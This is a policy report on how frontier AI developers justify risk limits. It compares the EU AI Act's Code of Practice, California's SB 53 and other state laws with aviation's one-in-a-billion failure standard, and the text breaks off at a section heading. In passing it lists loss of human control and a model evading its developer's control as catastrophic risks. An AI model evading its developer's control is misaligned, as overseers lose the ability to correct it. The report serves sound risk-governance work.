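# How developers of frontier AI justify the risk limits they set

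## What a risk criterion is and what justifying one involves

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their developers decide whether to release each model, and each release carries some danger. The model might help a criminal attack a power grid or a terrorist make a biological weapon, or it might escape human control. No test rules these harms out completely. A company that releases a model therefore accepts some level of risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In their example, the company could be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following the model's instructions.

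A risk criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that a company that does not state how much risk it tolerates still sets a limit implicitly, through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders find this limit hard to examine. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve of the safety frameworks that followed, which are developers' published policies on the risks they track, the limits they set and what they do when a model reaches those limits. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. The grades cover what the companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*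 (2026) reports that people who work on AI risk also have no widely agreed criteria for when a risk stops being acceptable.

### Risk and the ways to limit it

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC Guide 51, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The probability of harm from a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, depends on how exposed the hospital's computers are, how often someone attacks them, and whether the staff can limit the damage once an attack has begun. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so anyone who calls a product safe must have some limit in mind.

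Limits come in several forms. Suppose a developer worries that its next model will help criminals shut down hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The table gives four rules the developer might adopt, with invented numbers.

| Form | How the rule might read |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations goes through a full set of cyber tests. |
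| Capability threshold | If the model can break into a realistic copy of a hospital network without human help, release waits for extra safeguards. |
| Risk threshold | Release must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten or more patients by more than 0.1 percentage points. |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | The developer keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. |

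A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Anyone with the training records can check it, but it is only distantly connected to harm. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, beyond which the developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself, which is what people care about but also what developers find hardest to estimate. Koessler and colleagues count capability thresholds and risk thresholds as risk criteria, along with rules like ALARP that set no specific level. They exclude compute thresholds because computation is too poor a proxy for harm to determine whether a model may be released, and would use them only to identify models that need closer examination. Companies do not always use these terms in the same way. In 2023, OpenAI used "risk thresholds" to mean limits it had defined by capability.

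A limit must also specify whether it applies to residual or marginal risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are counted. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as a world in which rival models are already available. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, so long as the developer gives the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is difficult. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If every company compares its model with the latest rival, each increase in risk can look small while the total risk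 keeps rising.

### Numbers, ranges and words

A developer can state likelihood and severity on any of three scales. A quantitative scale uses single numbers, such as a 0.1% chance per year or ten deaths. A semi-quantitative scale uses ranges, such as 1–5% or 10,000–100,000 deaths. A qualitative scale uses words, such as "unlikely" and "severe". Regulators in other industries very rarely set risk thresholds in words alone, according to Koessler and colleagues. AI developers often do, and Stelling and colleagues found many thresholds that depend on terms like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

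Ranges and words commonly go into a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The example below is invented.

| Chance per year | No deaths | 1–9 deaths | 10 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (over 10%) | Reduce | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Possible (1–10%) | Accept | Reduce | Unacceptable |
| Unlikely (under 1%) | Accept | Accept | Reduce |

An assessor finds the row and the column for a scenario and reads the verdict where they meet. If the hospital attack has a 0.5% chance per year and would kill about twenty patients, it belongs in the bottom right cell, and the developer has to reduce the risk before going ahead. The limit the developer has to justify is the border between cells with different verdicts. Each scenario is rated separately, and TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in a Dutch engineering textbook, cautions that a matrix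 generally leaves out the cumulative effect of several possible events.

Many regulators set two separate numerical limits on the risk of death. Individual risk is the chance per year that an activity kills a given person. Societal risk is the chance that a single event kills many people at once. A limit on individual risk is not enough on its own because it does not account for how many people are exposed. The TU Delft chapter gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. On average, the fault kills one person per century if the maker sells 1,000 cars and 100 people a year if it sells 10 million, although the risk from each car is the same.

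The F-N curve is the usual way to show societal risk. It plots how often (F) events killing N or more people occur. *TU Delft's Risk Curve*, from the same textbook, builds one from two possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a probability of 1 in 100 per year, and the other would kill 100 people and has a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. The height of the curve at any N is the sum of the probabilities of all accidents that would kill at least N people. Up to 10 deaths, both accidents count, so the curve is at 0.011 per year. From 11 to 100 deaths, only the larger accident counts, so the curve drops to 0.001. Past 100, it is zero. The area under the curve equals the expected number of deaths, here 0.2 per year.

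A limit on this graph is a line that the curve should stay below:

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}$$

The constant $C$ is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the allowance falls as the death toll rises. With $\alpha = 1$, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, a rule the textbook calls risk neutral. With $\alpha = 2$ they must be a hundred times rarer, which builds in a special aversion to large disasters. (Both axes are normally logarithmic, so the limit appears as a straight line.)

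The Dutch limit for industrial installations has $C = 10^{-3}$ and $\alpha = 2$. It allows accidents with 10 or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years and accidents with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years. The two-accident system above would exceed the first limit by a factor of 1,100 and the second by a factor of 10,000. Dutch authorities can accept a risk above the limit, but they must give reasons for accepting any risk, even one below it.

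### Chance and ignorance

An analyst can draw an F-N curve from accident records or from a probabilistic model, according to *PSI's Accident Risk Assessment*, a page from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. Hardly any such records exist for the worst harms from AI, which changes the kind of uncertainty a developer faces.

In NUREG-1855, a guidance document, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in events, so study cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A casino that knows the odds on its roulette wheel still has aleatory uncertainty about the next spin. A gambler who suspects that the wheel is rigged also has epistemic uncertainty, and could reduce it by watching enough spins.

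The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into three types, and the hospital example has all of them. The developer may not know the value of an input, such as how often a fraudulent email written by the model fools a nurse (parameter uncertainty). It may not know how the inputs affect one another, such as whether criminals who work faster attack more hospitals or just work less (model uncertainty). And its analysis may leave out a way into the network that nobody thought of (completeness uncertainty).

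Older industries have reduced much of this ignorance through long experience. Stelling and colleagues note that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. Frontier AI has little such history. Koessler and colleagues add that researchers poorly understand how the systems work and why they fail, and that the relevant facts are split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about the people who might misuse them.

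A clean record is weak evidence that the risk of catastrophe is low. If a developer has released ten models and none has caused a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per release could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A thousand clean releases would lower that limit to 0.3%, but only if all the models were alike, and a new frontier model can do things that earlier ones could not.

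Developers and researchers have to estimate the risk by other means. They can build a risk model, which maps the steps from a source of danger to a harm, with or without probabilities. Where data are missing, they can use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists, though Ziosi and colleagues think its limits for frontier AI remain underexplored. A developer can also allow for error by leaving a safety margin, a gap between the limit and the level at which it acts. A margin doesn't make the estimate more accurate, but it specifies how much error the developer is prepared for, so outsiders can ask why it chose that amount.

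### The limit and the estimate

A risk estimate describes how much risk there is, while a limit sets how much is too much. *Risk management* (2018), ISO's general standard ISO 31000, puts them in different steps. An organisation first sets the scope of the exercise and its risk criteria. It then identifies the risks and analyses them to produce estimates, and evaluates the risks by comparing those estimates with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation treats it and checks the risk that remains. Guide 51 describes much the same process for product safety, under which suppliers should also consider misuse they could readily have predicted.

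A risk estimate and a risk limit need different arguments to support them. Better data can show that an estimate is wrong. A limit rests partly on values. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", and no test of a model can measure those values. So a developer may get one right and the other wrong. An excellent estimate that a release adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly attack does not show that this increase is acceptable, and a limit with broad public support offers little protection if the estimate is off by a factor of a hundred. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so it has to defend both the estimate and the limit.

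Capability thresholds make it easy to confuse a risk limit with a risk estimate. A developer that sets the threshold "The model must not be able to break into a hospital network without help" presumably believes that weaker models pose an acceptable risk. That belief is an estimate, and it needs a risk model to support it. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting such thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was.

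ISO recommends setting the criteria at the start, which helps prevent motivated reasoning. A company that has spent heavily on a model, and then learns that releasing it carries a 1% chance of disaster, has a strong incentive to conclude that 1% is acceptable. It can't adjust its limit this way if the limit was fixed beforehand. (With marginal risk, the developer has to estimate the baseline first, but it can still fix the limit before it estimates what the new model adds.) However, a company that can't move the limit can still bias its risk estimate downward, and Koessler and colleagues concede that risk thresholds strengthen the incentive to do so. Their remedies include using more assessors, some of them from outside the company, and having regulators check the estimates.

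ISO expects organisations to review the criteria they set in advance and amend them if necessary. If a limit is written down, others can at least see when it changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They also found that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adjustment or a retreat from the commitment unless the company logs its changes and the reasons for them.

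### Three questions to ask of any limit

The same three questions apply to a nuclear regulator, an aircraft certifier and an AI company.

Koessler and colleagues found that risk limits come from three main sources: the risks that people already accept in ordinary life, the limits of other industries, and an explicit weighing of costs and benefits. Most regulators seem to have copied existing limits, but these vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. A developer that borrows a limit therefore has to explain why it chose that one.

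A developer may handle uncertainty by giving a range instead of a single figure, leaving a safety margin, bringing in outside experts or holding back the release until it knows more. The response should fit the kind of uncertainty. For example, a margin that covers errors in the test scores may do nothing about an attack route that the tests never touched.

Justifying a risk criterion includes explaining why it is expressed in numbers or in words. With numbers, a developer can compare a cyber risk with a biological one in the same units, and outsiders have something definite to check. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can create a false sense of precision, and ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify. Words avoid false precision, but a developer that limits "severe" harm still has to explain what it counts as severe.

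## What European and American rules ask developers to justify

The British and South Korean governments secured voluntary promises from the companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Each of the sixteen companies promised to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them, according to the law firm Freshfields. The UK government announced at the end of the summit that 27 nations would also work on shared thresholds for severe risks.

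The EU, California, New York and Illinois have since made rules that carry penalties. Under the EU and California rules, the developer still picks the level of risk it will accept. These rules differ mainly in how much of that choice the developer has to explain.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU market. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

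The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), deals with risk limits. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is optional and that providers may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Even adhering to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

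About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation, but it still has to obey the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed the safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement that accompanies the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

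### What a signatory must write down

A signatory begins by identifying risks. It must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to democratic processes.

Measure 3.4 of the Code then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm from each risk. Signatories may give the estimate in numbers, ranges or words. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate", a matrix in words ("probability: unlikely" by "impact: high") and a matrix in percentages and euros, which the Code labels quantitative although its entries are ranges. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art estimation methods, which the glossary describes as those at the forefront of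 research, but they may still report the result in one word.

Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to set limits by defining "systemic risk tiers" for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The definition may also include risk estimates or other metrics. Every signatory therefore needs capability thresholds for the four compulsory risks, but not risk thresholds. For any other risk, the signatory may use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

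The signatory must also describe how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must then justify how this use of the tiers ensures that the risks are acceptable. This justification is the most demanding part of Measure 4.1, and it is partly circular. The Code does not state how much risk is acceptable, and its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria signatories use to decide this. A signatory therefore has to show that its criteria keep the risk acceptable, when those same criteria determine what "acceptable" means.

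CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the Code as letting providers choose the level of acceptable risk. It sees the requirement to set the criteria in advance as the main protection. Providers can revise their frameworks later, but they must record how and why in a changelog.

| What the signatory must write down | What it may decide for itself |
|---|---|
| The probability and severity of harm from each risk | Whether to use numbers, ranges or words |
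| Measurable capability tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | How many tiers to have and where they lie |
| How the tiers determine whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable | How much risk is acceptable |
| Details of the safety margins | How wide the margins are |
| Which safeguards each tier would call for, in outline | Which safeguards are appropriate |
| When it expects a model to pass the highest tier reached so far | How to make the forecast |
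| Whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed | Whether to give them any influence |
| The foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail | Which conditions those are |

Developers who rely on the Code must leave a safety margin that is "appropriate" for the risk and allows for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance because the testers failed to draw out everything the model could do. The safeguards may also fail because someone circumvents them or switches them off. Samwald and colleagues suggest looking at how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, but they give no minimum size or formula for the margin. They also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, but they apply it only to which risks a developer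 should identify, so it doesn't help the developer decide how wide a margin to leave.

A signatory may proceed with a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. By the time it releases a model, it normally has to send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The report includes a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. Signatories only have to publish summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outside researchers may never see the reasons for a limit.

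### American laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first state with a statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for those models.

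The text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk partly in numbers. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
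- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion are not a complete risk threshold, because they specify only severity. The definition describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". It also serves a different purpose from a risk threshold, since it determines which risks a developer has to address but not how much of each risk the developer may accept.

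The definition excludes some serious harms. A ransomware attack that killed twenty hospital patients and injured few others would have too few victims to count, unless it also did $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed sixty would not count if criminals had directed the model at every step, because the clause on cyberattacks requires a lack of human oversight. The EU Code's category of cyber risk is wider. It has no minimum number of deaths, and it includes help a model gives to human attackers.

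Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer does not have to justify where it sets the thresholds, and the section on frameworks does not mention a safety margin. It has to give reasons only when it materially changes its framework, and it must then publish the new version and its justification for the change within 30 days. A developer that starts with a lax threshold therefore has less to explain than one that starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it.

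The law does require developers to comply with their own frameworks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An amendment cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

SB 53 is stricter than the Code about one part of the baseline for marginal risk. A developer may disregard information from its model if the public can already find it in substantially similar form, but the source can't be another foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), so a textbook counts but a rival's chatbot doesn't. This makes it harder for companies to excuse dangerous information by pointing to one another's models. The Code does allow comparison with other models in its rules on protecting models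 from theft, which exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Under Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require such audits.

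Going by these accounts, developers in both states will write their own frameworks, as in California. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but would need a standard from outside it to conclude that the company's risk limit is too high.

### A strong and a weak justification

Take again the developer that fears its model will help criminals attack hospitals. It builds realistic copies of hospital networks and measures how often the model breaks into one without human help. Its framework states that a model with a success rate of 20% or more needs extra safeguards before release. The current model is well below that rate. This tier describes a capability, is measurable and lies ahead of the current model, so it meets the formal conditions of Measure 4.1. (The example and all its numbers are invented.)

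A strong justification would start from the harm. For example, a developer might estimate that, without its AI model, there is a 2% chance per year of an attack that kills ten or more patients. After consulting hospitals and patient groups, it decides that the release may add at most 0.1 percentage points to that chance, and explains why. Using its risk model, it estimates that an AI system with a 20% success rate would add between 0.02 and 0.1 points. The developer uses the higher estimate, which equals its limit, so it starts the tier at 20%.

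It then works out the margin. Better hacking tools could double the model's success rate after release, so the developer lowers the rate at which it acts from 20% to 10%. It also has to allow for luck in the tests. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would still fail 20 tests in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 failures would be weak evidence. The chance of 29 failures in a row is below 5%:

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

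The developer therefore releases the model without extra safeguards only if the model fails all 29 tests. This rule assumes the tests are independent, which may not hold if the networks are very similar. The developer tests a version without safeguards, so the result doesn't depend on protections that criminals might get around. It also explains how it combines this risk with the others to judge the overall risk, and lists what would undermine its argument, such as a tool that triples the success rate or a real attack by a route the tests left out.

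A weak justification could rest on the same tests. This time the developer sets the tier at 50% and acts at 45% to leave a margin. It writes that its experts judge models below the tier to give attackers only limited help, so the risk is "low", and that it considers low risks acceptable. It calls the overall risk acceptable because each separate risk is, although many small risks can add up to a large one. The developer has supplied everything on the list (a measurable tier, an estimate, a rule for using the tier, a reason and a margin), but it has not explained why the tier begins at 50%, what "low" means or which errors the five-point margin is supposed to cover.

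Some published wording is not much more specific. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a template for companies that want to follow the Code. In it, the developer decides whether a risk is unacceptable from test results, threat modelling, the scale and probability of harm, and "appropriate safety margins". That sentence does not show how these factors lead to a particular limit, though METR expected companies to adapt its wording. METR (2025) later published a template based on both the Code and SB 53, and cautioned that it did not believe the practices would reduce risks to acceptable levels. When the Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks with Measure 4.1 in November 2025, it found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds.

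It is uncertain whether the weak version would satisfy the AI Office. On a literal reading, it answers every point in Measure 4.1. But the Code also requires a state-of-the-art framework and an appropriate margin, and every measure is to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk. The AI Office could argue that a sentence about expert judgement doesn't meet these requirements. But it would have to challenge the quality of the reasoning, because the Code sets no level of risk that the developer has exceeded. In California, the developer could omit its reasons and just describe how its security team chooses thresholds. If it later moved the tier from 50% to 60%, it would probably have to publish a justification.

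### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

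The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce it, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

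Judging a justification takes expertise, and the EU has few people to do it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

Official guidance could also make the Code's vaguer terms more precise. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) does something similar for the commitment on who in a company is responsible for risk, partly by drawing on best practices from other safety-critical industries. Similar guidance on what makes a margin "appropriate" would give the AI Office firmer grounds for rejecting the 45% rule.

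### The case for leaving the level to developers, and the case against

Singer and colleagues defend an approach that trusts developers and verifies their claims. They argue that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. Frontier companies hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check what they claim. The evidence can then inform later laws, and Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 should be the last one. (Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, now works at the California agency that receives the incident reports.)

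Governments' record gives this argument some support. The shared thresholds they promised in Seoul had not appeared by January 2026, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes the thresholds governments have produced as vague or high-level. A numerical limit fixed in law today might be impossible to measure, or a new kind of model might soon make it irrelevant.

However, developers' expertise is a much stronger reason to let them choose testing methods than to let them set risk limits. A developer knows better than a regulator how to test its model, but it has no special knowledge of how much risk hospital patients should bear. It also earns the revenue from a release while other people face most of the danger. Verification only partly solves this problem, because inspectors can check a developer's risk estimate but not the values on which the limit partly rests.

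Martino Lena objects that the AI Office has to enforce definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed.

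Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make providers' choices visible without requiring any particular choice, and she does not ask the EU to set the level itself. Legislators could go further and make each developer state the probability and severity of harm it accepts, in units that others can compare, regardless of who should have the final say over the limit. The developer with the 50% tier would then have to replace "low" with a figure, and hospitals could object to that figure.

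## Civil aviation: one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators assigned numbers to words like "low" decades ago. American rules require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as a chance on the order of one in a billion ($10^{-9}$) per flight hour. A failure is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The figure appears in an FAA advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), rather than in the rule itself, so manufacturers may propose other ways to show that they comply.

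### Where the billion comes from

British regulators derived the limit from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. According to the history in the FAA's circular, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours.

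A manufacturer can check a total like this only by analysing every dangerous failure in the aircraft and adding up the results, which the regulators found impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total. (A failure condition is a state such as the loss of all elevator control, whichever faults led to it.)

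$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1*. The steps have very different foundations:

| Step | Result per flight hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of severe accidents | 1 in 1 million | Accident history, rounded |
| Share caused by aircraft systems (10%) | 1 in 10 million | Rough estimate |
| New designs should do no worse | At most 1 in 10 million | Value judgement |
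| Equal division among 100 failure conditions | At most 1 in 1 billion each | Convention |

Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities wrote in *System Design and Analysis* that it "seems reasonable" to hold new designs to the existing rate, and that they assumed the 100 conditions "arbitrarily". If an aircraft instead had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause an average of one catastrophe per million flight hours, the same rate the regulators had originally counted from all causes.

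The value judgement is also less settled than the table suggests. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, starts from a rate of about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. Systems would then have caused four accidents per ten million hours, so a target of one per ten million would have required a fourfold improvement. The FAA's account fits the dates better, since the Concorde standard came first. Both accounts justify the same number, but the FAA's does so by the risk people already accepted and Vertical's by a wish to reduce that risk.

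Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a failure at the limit of one in a billion flight hours has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. That roughly matches the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody expects during the life of all aircraft of that type. But if all 100 failure conditions were at the limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average over those 30 years. The FAA says its numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

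The FAA now defends the numbers mainly by their results. It says it has kept the Concorde values because the safety that aircraft systems have achieved in service is still acceptable. The limit came from a partly arbitrary calculation, but it now has the support of decades of experience with aircraft certified under it.

### How a manufacturer shows compliance

A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists what each system does and how bad it would be if the system stopped working or did the wrong thing. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The design must also ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophic one.

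The usual way to satisfy this rule is redundancy, and the usual way to calculate the remaining risk is a fault tree. The analyst puts the catastrophe at the top and works down to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. Suppose an aircraft loses elevator control only if three hydraulic systems all fail, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is

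$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-12}$$

which is a thousand times better than the limit. But suppose all three sets of pipes run past the same oxygen bottle, and the bottle bursts once in 100 million hours. The risk is now about $10^{-8}$ per hour, ten times over the limit. The design also breaks the rule on single failures, because one burst bottle can bring down the aircraft. Manufacturers therefore have to look for common causes like this one, including leaking fluids, shared power supplies and maintenance errors.

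A backup may also have failed long before anyone needs it. The FAA's guidance on hidden failures is to keep the chance that the backup is already broken to 1 in 1,000 or less, for example by checking it often. The failure that would make the backup necessary can then happen up to once in a million flight hours, and the combination will still happen no more than once in a billion.

The FAA accepts that component failure rates are usually too imprecise to give an accurate result, and it treats a calculated risk of up to three times $10^{-9}$ as "on the order of" the limit. But it expects manufacturers to account for uncertainty conservatively. If a manufacturer can't validate an important assumption, it should build extra caution into the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is wrong. Once there is enough data from the aircraft in service, the manufacturer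 can relax some of this caution, for instance by inspecting a part less often.

The FAA generally rejects a purely numerical argument that a failure is extremely improbable. A calculated risk below $10^{-9}$ does not help a manufacturer if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Some risks are left out of the calculation, and the largest exemption is for software. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on pilots' errors, so manufacturers have to show that the crew would notice a problem and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it. It exempts certain evacuation equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The FAA also leaves sabotage out of its definition of external events.

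### Why software has no number

Engineers can measure how often hydraulic pumps wear out. Software does not wear out, but it fails when the aircraft meets a situation that triggers a design mistake present from the start. The JAA excluded software from the numerical method because nobody could feasibly assess how many errors, or what kind, remained after development and testing.

A manufacturer could try to get around this by running the software for a very long time and counting failures. Suppose the software fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate at which a clean run this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

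$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

The manufacturer therefore needs 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to lower the bound to one failure in a billion hours. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years. The test conditions would also have to match real flights, and the hours already completed might no longer count if the software changed.

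Two NASA researchers reached similar figures in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) for a somewhat stricter requirement, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to appear. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten at once.

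Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. In one, engineers track how quickly a program improves as they fix its bugs, and extrapolate. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli found that the last bug engineers would have to fix would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut copies the three hydraulic systems. Separate teams write several versions of the same program, and the computer takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, the calculated risk is again very low. However, programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can miss this. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence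 would imply a joint failure about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million, a century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion by a different statistical method. They calculated that an observer with no prior opinion of a program, after seeing it run for some time without failing, should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. Anyone who wants to claim much more than the tests can show must already have strong reasons to trust the program.

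### Required practices in place of a number

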